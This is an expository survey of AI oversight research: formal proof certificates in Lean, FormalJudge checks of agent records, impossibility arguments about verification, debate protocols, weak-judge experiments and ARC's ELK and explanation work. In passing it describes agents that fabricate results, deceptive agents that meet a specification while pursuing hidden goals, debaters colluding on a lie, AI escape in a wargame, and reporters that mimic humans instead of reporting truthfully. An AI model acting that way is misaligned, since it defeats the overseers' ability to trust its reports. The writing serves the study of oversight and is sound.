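- Suppose ZFC∞ proves the statement. The proof uses only finitely many axioms, so some fixed number n of inaccessible cardinals is enough. By a construction of Benjamin Werner's from 1997, Lean can build a structure that satisfies ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals, and the statement is true there. Lean also proves that the numbers and sets of numbers in this structure match its own. The statement is therefore true of Lean's own numbers.
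- Suppose Lean proves the statement. In Carneiro's set-theoretic structure for Lean, the statement is true. ZFC∞ proves that the numbers in that structure match its own, so it proves the statement too.

The argument depends on the numbers matching, because Lean can also build a structure that satisfies ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC), and one of that structure's numbers encodes a supposed proof of a contradiction in ZFC. Since the numbers do match, anyone who accepts ZFC∞ can accept a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, provided Lean's kernel is correct. The theorem also covers most of everyday analysis, because real numbers and continuous functions can be coded as sets of natural numbers, but it does not cover statements about all functions from real numbers to real numbers.

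### When the prover uses stronger axioms

Suppose an overseer accepts ZFC but has doubts about inaccessible cardinals. It receives a Lean proof of an arithmetical statement, verifies that the proof is valid in Lean, and has to decide what to conclude.

The overseer could try to translate the proof into ZFC. In Rute and Hanson (2026), another online discussion, James Hanson observes that each arithmetical theorem of ZFC∞ needs only finitely many inaccessible cardinals. Many proofs probably need none, but removing them is laborious. Kevin Buzzard, who is formalising a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, reports in Buzzard and Rute (2025) that Carneiro has considered processing Lean proofs to show that they don't need inaccessible cardinals, but this is apparently hard in practice because universes occur everywhere in Lean's theory. Bresolin and Mamino suggest a different translator, from Lean into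 Isabelle/ZF, a proof assistant based on set theory, though someone would first have to formalise Carneiro's construction there. This translator would help an overseer that distrusts Lean's logic or its kernel, but the translated proofs could still depend on inaccessible cardinals.

A conservation result would make translation unnecessary, but none can cover all arithmetical statements here, because the stronger axioms prove the arithmetical statement Con(ZFC), which ZFC cannot prove if it is consistent. The overseer could instead assume only that ZFC∞ is consistent. That would be enough to trust Lean proofs of universal claims, such as "this program never deletes a file", but not a proof of the twin prime conjecture.

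Otherwise the overseer can add the axioms about inaccessible cardinals to its own theory, or refuse to accept the conclusion. If it adds them, it can use everything the prover can derive from them, but the axioms may be false. If it refuses, it can still record that the statement follows from the stronger axioms, and use that result if it later accepts them.

*climber*, a project in Lean's public package registry, Reservoir, requires a certificate before it adds axioms to a theory. It starts with T₀, a weak logic of "if … then" statements. A language model proposes a new kind of axiom and a Lean proof that every axiom of that kind is true. The axioms join the theory only if Lean's kernel accepts the proof. A Lean proof also shows that no theory built this way contains a contradiction.

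One addition is Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, which is true whether p and q are true or false. The project shows that T₀ cannot prove it by using a three-valued truth table with the values "false", "middle" and "true". Every theorem of T₀ always comes out "true" under this table, but Peirce's law comes out "middle" when p is "middle" and q is "false". Another addition is the reflection principle for T₀, whose certificate is a proof in Lean that T₀ is sound.

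The project's description calls it a one-step skeleton, and it covers only this simple logic. The gate works because Lean's logic is far stronger than T₀. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem means that, if Lean is consistent, the gate can never admit an axiom that implies Lean's consistency. We can infer that an overseer could use such a gate to strengthen a cautious working theory, but only with axioms that the logic of its checker already supports.

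### AI-written proofs in 2026

By 2026 AI systems had begun to supply both proofs and certificates for problems that had defeated mathematicians. skybrian-links quotes Buzzard's account of one case. In June Boris Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, guided ChatGPT to a Lean proof of a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős. The proof assumed nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. A year earlier Buzzard had thought formalising some of the number theory involved was a fantasy. He found some of the code "horrible", but soon concluded that it contained a proof.

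Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports that in August OpenAI published results, with Lean formalisations, on ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem, but Willison notes that it did not reveal how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. That number matters for estimating how capable the model is, but not for judging the proofs, since a valid certificate is equally good however many attempts preceded it.

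The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. According to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026), about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. A reader can accept those results after checking the statements and running the code. The reader has to check the statements because the proof checker would reject a wrong sign in a proof step but would not detect one in the statement. For the other roughly 400 papers, somebody has to follow the argument.

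On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems. Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026) that a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), the committee objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it. A proof-checking kernel can't determine whether the definitions in a formal statement capture what physicists mean by a quantum field theory, or who deserves credit for the ideas, so computer checking left those questions to experts.

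### Formal checks on an agent's conduct

Most of what an overseer wants to know about an AI agent is not a theorem. In *FORMALJUDGE*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) try to bring formal checking to records of what agents did. Their example is a user who asks for a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that, if the trip includes a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. FormalJudge handles the case in four steps:

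1. A language model breaks the request down into separate facts to establish, such as the total cost and the two dates.
2. Ordinary software reads these facts from the agent's records where it can. A language model answers the remaining questions one at a time, seeing only the relevant part of the record.
3. The system writes the requirements as formulas in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification. Here they are "total cost ≤ budget" and "if there is a flight, check-in date ≥ arrival date".
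4. Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, determines whether the formulas hold. The cost is within the budget, but check-in is a day before arrival, so the verdict is "unsafe".

The second formula does not quite match the request. It would allow a hotel booking from 18 March, which would leave the traveller without a room for two nights. Z3 would apply the formula without error and still give the wrong answer.

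Zhou and colleagues compared FormalJudge with other methods on the records of seven agents, using Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge throughout. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across those agents.

| Test | Language model judging directly | Language model writing Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe behaviour when using tools | 53–72% | 59–72% | 72–84% |
| Keeping to a user's requirements | 59–74% | 62–76% | 64–82% |
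| Detecting fabricated results | 61–71% | 70–80% | 90–97% |

They report an average improvement of 16.6% over language-model judges. A judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) was over 90% accurate at detecting deception by agents with 72 billion. Judges without the formal step did worse as the agents became larger.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with a majority vote of three leading models that each judged every record three times. One of the three was Claude Opus 4.5, the judge in the main comparison, so the judge and the standard may share some errors. Zhou and colleagues attribute the advantage over Python to mathematical proof, which covers cases that a test might miss. But after extracting the facts, the system only has to evaluate formulas such as 750 ≤ 800, which Python does just as reliably. The gain may come mostly from asking the language model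 many small questions instead of one large one.

In a further experiment, the agents received the formal verdict and the formulas, then tried again. Claude Opus 4.5's score on the safety test rose from 70.7% to 99.8% after three rounds. This feedback is useful for correcting honest mistakes. The result is weaker evidence that the method would work against a deceptive agent, since Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that someone could design an agent to satisfy the specification while pursuing a hidden goal. They trace most of FormalJudge's remaining errors to the two steps that rely on language models, breaking down the request and extracting the facts.

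### Whether a supervisor must match the system it supervises

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that supervision cannot give a lasting guarantee for a general AI system. The argument starts from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Under this theorem, no program can determine, for every program it receives, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

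No test can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a safety property such as "never deletes a file". For any program M that does not touch files, we can build a second program that runs M and then deletes a file if M halts. The second program is safe exactly when M runs forever, so a perfect safety test would also determine whether M halts. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every M.

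Gumbau Mezquita then argues that proposals for scalable oversight face a dilemma. A supervisor weaker than the system can inspect only part of its behaviour, so the system could misbehave in the rest. To prevent this, the supervisor would have to represent everything the system might do. It would then be as expressive as the system, and so a general AI that needs its own supervisor, and the same problem would arise for each supervisor added.

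The weaker side of the dilemma depends on a narrow definition of a verifier, as something that looks at a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs. The argument is sound for testing, because a system that behaves well on every tested input and badly on all others will pass, even if the tester adds new inputs at every stage. Gumbau Mezquita holds that any verifier that finishes its work must operate this way. But a verifier can also read a program's code and a proof about it. The proof about odd squares covers infinitely many numbers in a few lines, and a proof about a program can cover all its inputs in the same way.

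The other side of the dilemma treats a supervisor as a general AI if it is Turing-complete, meaning it can run any program. But ordinary programming languages are Turing-complete and are not intelligent. The result about towers of supervisors also assumes that every supervisor modifies itself, which a proof checker does not need to do.

Rice's theorem concerns tests that give the right answer for every program. An overseer can instead accept only programs that come with a valid proof of safety, an arrangement called proof-carrying code. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the overseer never has to decide whether a program without a proof is safe.

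The same reply applies to systems that change themselves. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive the next modification, and concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. But a particular system may come with a proof that covers all its future versions. Suppose every output passes through a fixed filter that removes one dangerous command, and the system can rewrite anything except the filter. Its behaviour may keep changing forever, but it will never issue that command. Gumbau Mezquita would count the filter as a restriction on self-modification, and accepts that such restrictions can avoid the impossibility result by giving up some capability. The disagreement is partly about whether a system restricted this way still counts as general.

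Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so a long random text has high complexity and a million zeros have low complexity. Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and the policy it should obey as one text x. The theorem is that, for any sound theory whose proofs a program can list, there is a limit beyond which the theory proves no statement of the form

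x complies with the policy, and the complexity of x is greater than n.

To see why, suppose the theory proved such a statement for some very large n. A short program could search the theory's proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, and then output x. Apart from a fixed part, this program only has to contain n, which takes about as many symbols as n has digits. The program would therefore be much shorter than n, although x is supposed to have no program that short.

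Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given complexity. This does not follow, because the only obstacle is proving that x is complex. Suppose the policy is that x must end in 0. Half of all binary texts comply, including extremely complex ones, and a verifier can certify each of them by checking its last digit, even though the theory can't prove how complex these texts are.

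For other policies, the conclusion is true for a different reason. Suppose the policy is never to delete a file, and the overseer's theory is sound and proves every safe program safe. One could then run any program while searching for a proof of its safety, and eventually either the program would delete a file or the search would find a proof. This would determine whether any given program is safe, which Rice's theorem shows no general method can do. So some safe programs have no proof of safety in the overseer's theory.

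Hasan recommends that each case come with its own proof. This spares the overseer the search for one but does not let it approve any more cases, because a program with no proof in the overseer's theory cannot come with one. An overseer that requires proofs will therefore refuse some safe systems. How much this matters depends on whether developers can build useful systems with proofs in mind, which the theorems do not settle.

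Requiring proofs also has practical drawbacks. Gumbau Mezquita points out that a system which must prove each action safe before taking it cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too complex, and that one which must be checked again after every modification is unavailable during the check. An overseer can demand proofs only of properties that someone has defined exactly, and in FormalJudge's example, even a hotel rule that compared only two dates went wrong. A proof may also be too long to check in full, in which case the overseer might have to rely on a second system to point out which step to check.

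## Judging by debate between stronger systems

A judge who cannot check every step of an argument can ask two rival systems to find the step that matters, an arrangement researchers call debate. Each system gains if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's false claims, and the judge only has to settle the small question on which they finally disagree. As with a certificate, the judge can reach a verdict without reproducing either system's reasoning, but the verdict's reliability depends on how hard the systems try to expose each other's errors.

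### A debate about eight numbers

Suppose that two systems, Alice and Bob, can see this list of eight numbers:

14, 9, 23, 5, 31, 8, 17, 12.

The judge can add, but has time to look up only one number on the list. Alice claims that the total is 129. Bob disagrees, and is right, because the total is 119. The debate has three rounds:

1. Alice has to give a sum for each half of the list, and says 51 for the first four numbers and 78 for the last four. Bob challenges the 78.
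2. Alice splits the 78 into 39 for the fifth and sixth numbers and 39 for the seventh and eighth. Bob challenges the seventh and eighth.
3. Alice says that these two numbers are 17 and 22. Bob challenges the 22.

The judge looks up the eighth number, finds 12, and rules for Bob.

In each round the judge confirms that Alice's two new figures add up to the disputed one. If the disputed figure is false, at least one of the new figures must be false too, and Bob can challenge it. Alice can choose where to put the error but can't get rid of it. If Alice had claimed 119 and given true figures throughout, Bob would have lost whichever half Bob challenged. A list of a million numbers would take twenty rounds, and the judge would still look up only one number.

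The judge learns that Alice's figures contain an error without working out the correct total. A win for Alice would be weaker evidence, because if Bob had challenged the first four numbers by mistake, she could have given true figures from then on and won with a false total. A valid formal proof doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on anyone else having looked for errors.

### Questioning a single prover

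Debate grew out of the theory of interactive proofs, which dates from 1985. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. An honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement, but no prover can convince it of a false one, except with a small probability.

In a standard example, a colour-blind verifier holds a red ball and a green ball that look the same to it. The prover claims that the colours differ. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether it swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the prover could only guess, and would have about one chance in a million of being right twenty times in a row. After twenty right answers, the verifier has good reason to believe that the colours differ, although it still can't see the difference.

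Complexity theory describes which problems a verifier can settle in this way. The verifier runs in polynomial time, which means it takes at most some fixed power of the question's length in steps. It can solve the problems in the class P alone. If it receives certificates, it can confirm the answer "yes" for problems in NP, such as whether a number has a factor in a given range. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, along with problems such as perfect play in board games with a limited number of moves. Adi Shamir proved that a verifier that questions one prover with unlimited computing power can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE.

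Shamir's theorem requires exact instructions for the computation, but an overseer's question may depend on human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair. Theorists represent such judgement as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, report a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-prover method works efficiently for every computation that consults an oracle. The eight-number list shows the difficulty if each lookup counts as a question to the oracle. The total changes if any one number changes, so without Bob the judge would have to look up all eight.

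### Debaters with unlimited power

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge. They proved that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, over polynomially many steps, gives the correct answer. Unlike Shamir's theorem, this result still holds if the computation consults an oracle.

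To see where the power comes from, let H be the test that the judge applies and q the question. If Alice makes one statement x, the judge can settle questions of the form

∃x H(q, x),

which are the problems in NP. If Bob may reply with a statement y, the judge can settle questions of the form

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y).

Alice names an x, and if some y refutes it, Bob will name that y. The judge doesn't have to search through every reply, because Bob has an incentive to find a good one. Each further exchange adds another "there is" and "for all" to the question the debate can settle, and polynomially many exchanges are enough to decide any problem in PSPACE.

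Irving and colleagues use repeated halving to count the prime numbers below 2¹⁰⁰. After about 100 rounds, the judge only has to test whether one number is prime. The same method works for a long simulation, as long as the simulation has a last step. Alice states the situation at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains an error. A debate can therefore settle whether a program that uses little memory deletes a file within its first 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The theorem does not cover the claim that a program with unlimited memory never deletes a file.

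The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who always applies the test correctly. Real debaters have limited computing power, so Irving and colleagues also rely on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each image. With pixels chosen at random, it recognised 59.4% of the digits. In the debates, one system argued for the true digit and another for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge then chose correctly for 88.9% of the images. The system arguing for the false digit had to name it at the start, and without this rule the figure fell to 74.4%. The debate percentages aren't directly comparable with the 59.4%,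 because with the rule the judge chose between two digits instead of ten.

According to a more recent theoretical paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), for any problem that debate can decide, there is a debate in which the judge inspects only a few places in the transcript. The number of places grows in proportion to the logarithm of the question's length, so squaring the length only doubles the number.

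### Limiting the honest side's work

A theorem about debaters with unlimited power leaves open whether an honest system with limited computing power could win. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which the honest side needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the task is.

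In their simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of the reasoning, Bob picks one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice could change her story when challenged, so the judge may also question copies of each debater that cannot communicate with each other.

People's judgements vary, so a second protocol uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because its method is flawed. She must state how likely a human is to agree, say 75%. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. The honest side then wins at least three fifths of the time, and repeating the debate can raise this rate.

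The guarantee for this protocol depends on a number K, which limits how much a small change in the human answers can change the probability of the final result. The number of judgements grows with K² and not with the length of the task, but with K = 1 the published protocol still requires roughly 20 million judgements of the single disputed step. The constants were probably chosen to make the proof easy rather than to estimate how many judgements would be needed in practice.

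Both protocols assume that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and that Alice can write out an argument of polynomial length that humans could check in full, given enough time. Doubly-efficient debate therefore greatly reduces the amount of checking needed, but does not help with arguments that humans could not settle however long they spent checking.

### Flaws that neither side can find

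If Alice doesn't have to write out the whole argument, the debaters can divide the question as they go, as they did with the eight numbers. Bob won that debate because Bob could tell which half contained the error. But a dishonest Alice can divide a question so that nobody can find the error.

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. A quick test shows Bob that the number is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors, and there is no known fast method for finding them on an ordinary computer. Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root into eight ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both systems know that exactly one of these eight claims is false, but neither knows which. Bob can only guess, and will probably choose a range where Alice's claim is true. Beth Barnes described this as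 the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's role. Alice, the prover, still divides the question into smaller claims, but Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability instead of choosing one to challenge. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. She gains in proportion to Bob's error if she is right about the direction, and loses in proportion to it if she is wrong.

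In the example, Bob can say that exactly one of the eight claims is false and that each is equally likely to be false. Each claim then has a 7/8 probability of being true, while the probability that all eight are true is zero, which fits Bob's view that the number is not prime. Suppose Alice picks a claim at random and says that 7/8 is too low. Seven times out of eight, the claim is true and Alice gains 1/8. The other time, it is false and Alice loses 7/8. Alice's average gain is zero, so Alice can't profit without knowing where the factor is. Bob no longer has to find the flaw to defeat the argument.

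Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees:

- **For an honest prover.** Alice can secure a positive average reward against any estimator, if Alice can answer every smaller question and the division is stable.
- **Against a dishonest prover.** For any strategy Alice uses, there is an estimator that limits Alice's average reward according to how often Alice's answers are correct. The estimator needs somewhat more computing power than Alice, but the division need not be stable.

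A division is stable with constant ρ if, whenever each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do. A few bad studies would not change the majority, and ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

A long proof is different, because one wrong step ruins it. If Alice keeps dividing a proof into two halves, ρ is 2 at every division, and the reward the theorem guarantees to an honest prover halves each time. For a proof with many steps, the reward becomes so small that, by the theorem's bounds, protecting that reward from a dishonest prover could take more computing than checking every step. We can infer that the method is best suited to conclusions supported by plenty of overlapping evidence and offers little help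 with long formal proofs.

The protocol may reject a true claim if Alice can find only unstable arguments for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol could not distinguish such an argument from a dishonest one. The number of parts must also be small, because the bound on Bob's work contains the factor 2³ᑫ for q parts, which is 64 for two parts and about 17 million for eight. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

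### What the judge needs in place of a simulation

These methods need a question that breaks into parts, a judge who judges the smallest part correctly, and debaters with opposed incentives, and each of these conditions can fail. The judge doesn't have to translate a debater's reasoning, prove it consistent or trust its theorems in advance.

Breaking a question into parts can let a judge decide it even when the subject is unfamiliar. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters could narrow their dispute to a single inference, which the judge could check without knowing what all its terms mean. But some questions depend on weighing many considerations at once, such as whether a research plan is promising. If the only ways to divide such a question are unstable or hide their flaws, the guarantees either do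 not apply or lead the judge to reject a sound argument.

Judging the smallest part correctly is hard because a liar will steer the debate towards questions the judge gets wrong. In the experiment with digits, the judge's mistakes on random pixels were spread over many digits, but the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9. The judge was especially easy to persuade that a 5 was an 8. A judge's average accuracy can therefore overstate its reliability in a debate. Irving and colleagues also worry that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

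Debaters no longer have opposed incentives if both can gain by supporting the same lie, and programs that read each other's code can learn to cooperate. The debaters also need similar abilities, since a weak opponent will miss errors. Chen and colleagues try to do without a second system. Their main method covers computations whose result stays the same even if a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose the result stays the same despite errors in up to 1% of the answers. If more than 1% are wrong, a verifier that checks 500 at random has less than a 1% chance of missing every error. The verifier must also confirm that the prover asked the right questions, which is hard when later questions depend on earlier answers. The prover must send a checksum, a short summary of all its questions and answers, at the start so that it can't change its record later. This method cannot replace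 Bob in the eight-number debate, because one wrong number changes the total.

### Measurements of weak judges

Engels and colleagues based their estimates for a 400-point Elo gap on four games between language models. They calculated these estimates using the best number of intermediate overseers.

| Game | Task of the overseer | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden enemy through discussion and voting | 13.5% |
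| Debate | A judge picks the correct side after three rounds | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

The estimate of 51.7% for debate is almost no better than chance, since a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time. Random players almost never win the other games, which makes debate look far better by comparison. The estimate comes from lines fitted to the results of the games, not from a direct test at that gap. The trends within the debates are more encouraging. On the main set of questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On another set, general ability made little difference to either judging or misleading.

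Many experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier findings that judges do worse under consultancy when the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that this can make consultancy look weaker than it is, because the consultant may have to defend an answer it would not have given. Debate's clearest successes come from tests in which only the debaters can read a text. Earlier experiments found smaller gains when the debaters had better reasoning instead of more information, as in mathematics and coding.

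*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that the effect of debate depends on the judge. The study used questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries and included 507 human participants. Debate helped the humans more reliably than it helped the AI judges. When the AI judges were not told to adopt particular prior beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Both models were already right about 85% of the time without debate, so this was not a severe test of a weak judge.

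*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a method in which two systems work through their disagreements step by step to try to reach a consensus. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, while two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The comparison used only one pair of systems, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. If the pattern holds more widely, it weakens the case for debate, which is meant to help judges who are much weaker than the debaters. But seeking consensus removes the opposed incentives that protect the judge, so the method may be less safe with systems that would agree on a lie.

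### Judging safety research

Some of the judgements that overseers most need involve nothing that anyone can look up. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement was 53% before the discussions and 68% afterwards among the judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, which left 92 pairs and an estimated human agreement of 77%.

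In August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs. There were only 92 pairs, so each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, and almost all the models scored close enough to 50% that they may have been guessing. More capable models were not clearly better at this kind of judgement. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance here.

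A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that both sides had too little time, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 used few words and could not search the web. The models also judged alone, so the test does not show whether a debate would have helped them.

Models do much better when they can learn from results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and let them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding system carried out. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the best human expert attempts with less than half the computing. The model could use the result of each experiment to correct its next choice, whereas a model comparing two proposals in TASTE never found out how either would turn out.

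## Trained models: translating concepts instead of axioms

Unlike a theory, a language model (a neural network that has learned to predict text) has no fixed list of axioms. Its assertions depend on the wording of the question, the documents supplied with it, and usually a random choice among likely next words. It can affirm a statement in one conversation, deny it in another and still give mostly sensible answers, unlike an inconsistent theory. An overseer therefore has no fixed set of theorems to translate, and the exact results about interpretation do not apply directly.

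A model's knowledge of a situation is encoded in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. Training determines what these numbers represent, and no programmer writes down their meaning. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) expect trained models to mix many methods, such as rules of thumb, deduction, and different pictures of the world for different situations.

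An overseer might still be able to translate concepts. A person may think "the diamond is in the vault", while a model represents the same fact as a pattern in thousands of numbers. A translation would compute the person's concept from the model's numbers. In logic, a translation is correct if the simulating theory proves the translated axioms. Researchers need another standard of correctness for translating concepts.

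### Asking a model what it knows

Christiano and colleagues' report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses the example of a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and it carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to humans. Some videos look good only because the actions tamper with the camera. A system that correctly predicts the false picture seems to have inferred that the tampering will happen. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the system to report facts like this.

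The obvious method is to add a reporter, a part of the network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answers, and hope it also answers honestly in harder cases.

To examine this hope, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables whose arrows show which variables depend on which. The human's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net instead has a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. Training could produce either of two reporters:

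- **The direct translator** computes the human's variables from the predictor's. It finds the point where the diamond is and reports whether that point is inside the vault.
- **The human simulator** takes only the video and the actions from the predictor. It works out what a human who saw them would conclude, and reports that.

In the training cases the human's conclusions are right, so the two reporters give identical answers and the training data can't distinguish them. When the tampering is too subtle for a human to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the training answers include any human mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

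The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are more varied. A direct translator's answers should vary more because they depend on everything the predictor has worked out, while a human simulator's depend only on what a human would see. But a dishonest reporter could use the predictor's activations as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a human would consider possible given the video, and then describe it. Its answers would vary more without being any more honest.

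Logic has a similar problem. Gödel–Bernays set theory proves the translation of Con(ZF) under one choice of which objects count as numbers and refutes it under another, though both choices satisfy the basic axioms of arithmetic. So in both settings a translation can pass many checks and still be about the wrong things. But no rule guarantees that a reporter that is honest on easy questions will be honest on hard ones, whereas in logic the rules of inference extend a translation's correctness from the axioms to every theorem.

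### Explaining a network from its weights

The 2021 report expressed hope for significant progress by the end of 2022. By 2026 ARC was working on the more basic problem of explaining why a network behaves as it does. Christiano gave an example in *Returning to ARC* (August 2026). GPT-5.6's success rate on random mathematics problems can be measured by testing it, but nobody can work out that rate by analysing the network. Christiano compares this with mathematics and physics, where people have eventually explained almost every surprising result of a computation.

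The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by Mike Winer, sets out ARC's current plan. ARC would record the structure that training adds to a network, use it to estimate how often the network will cause a catastrophe, and then train the network to lower that estimate. The estimate has to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it never relies on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. An estimate that did would fail on a model that behaves well in tests but not elsewhere.

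Winer illustrates the difference by estimating the average score of the numbers up to 2³⁰, where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. If 520 of 1,000 random numbers score +1 and 480 score −1, sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate might presume that the two scores are equally common and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's. The 1,000 results then affect only their own share of the average, so the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

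The presumption may be wrong, and the estimate could then be very bad. ARC's working belief is that every such failure has an explanation, and that adding this explanation to the method would correct the estimate.

ARC has made this work for some simple networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through it. They start with how the inputs are distributed and calculate how the activations are distributed at each layer. They describe these distributions using averages, measures of how pairs of activations vary together, and higher-order terms for departures from a bell curve. For example, many networks replace negative activations with zero. If an activation follows a standard bell curve, one can calculate without sampling that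 its average after this step is about 0.4.

For networks of a fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the method provably reaches a given small error n times faster than sampling, where n is the number of neurons in a layer. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, its mean squared error was sometimes over 100 times lower than sampling's for the same amount of computing. Its advantage was larger for rare events, which matters for estimating the risk of a catastrophe. However, these networks were untrained, with random weights, and their inputs were also random.

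Trained networks are harder because learning adds structure that the estimate must account for. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. Finished weights may also be unreadable in the worst case. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from its code beyond what its inputs and outputs reveal. ARC therefore wants to watch the structure form during training.

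Winer also describes the hope, closer to ELK, of detecting when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. Nobody has turned this idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside for now. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but less than 50% likely that finding them will be about as easy as finding the behaviours they explain.

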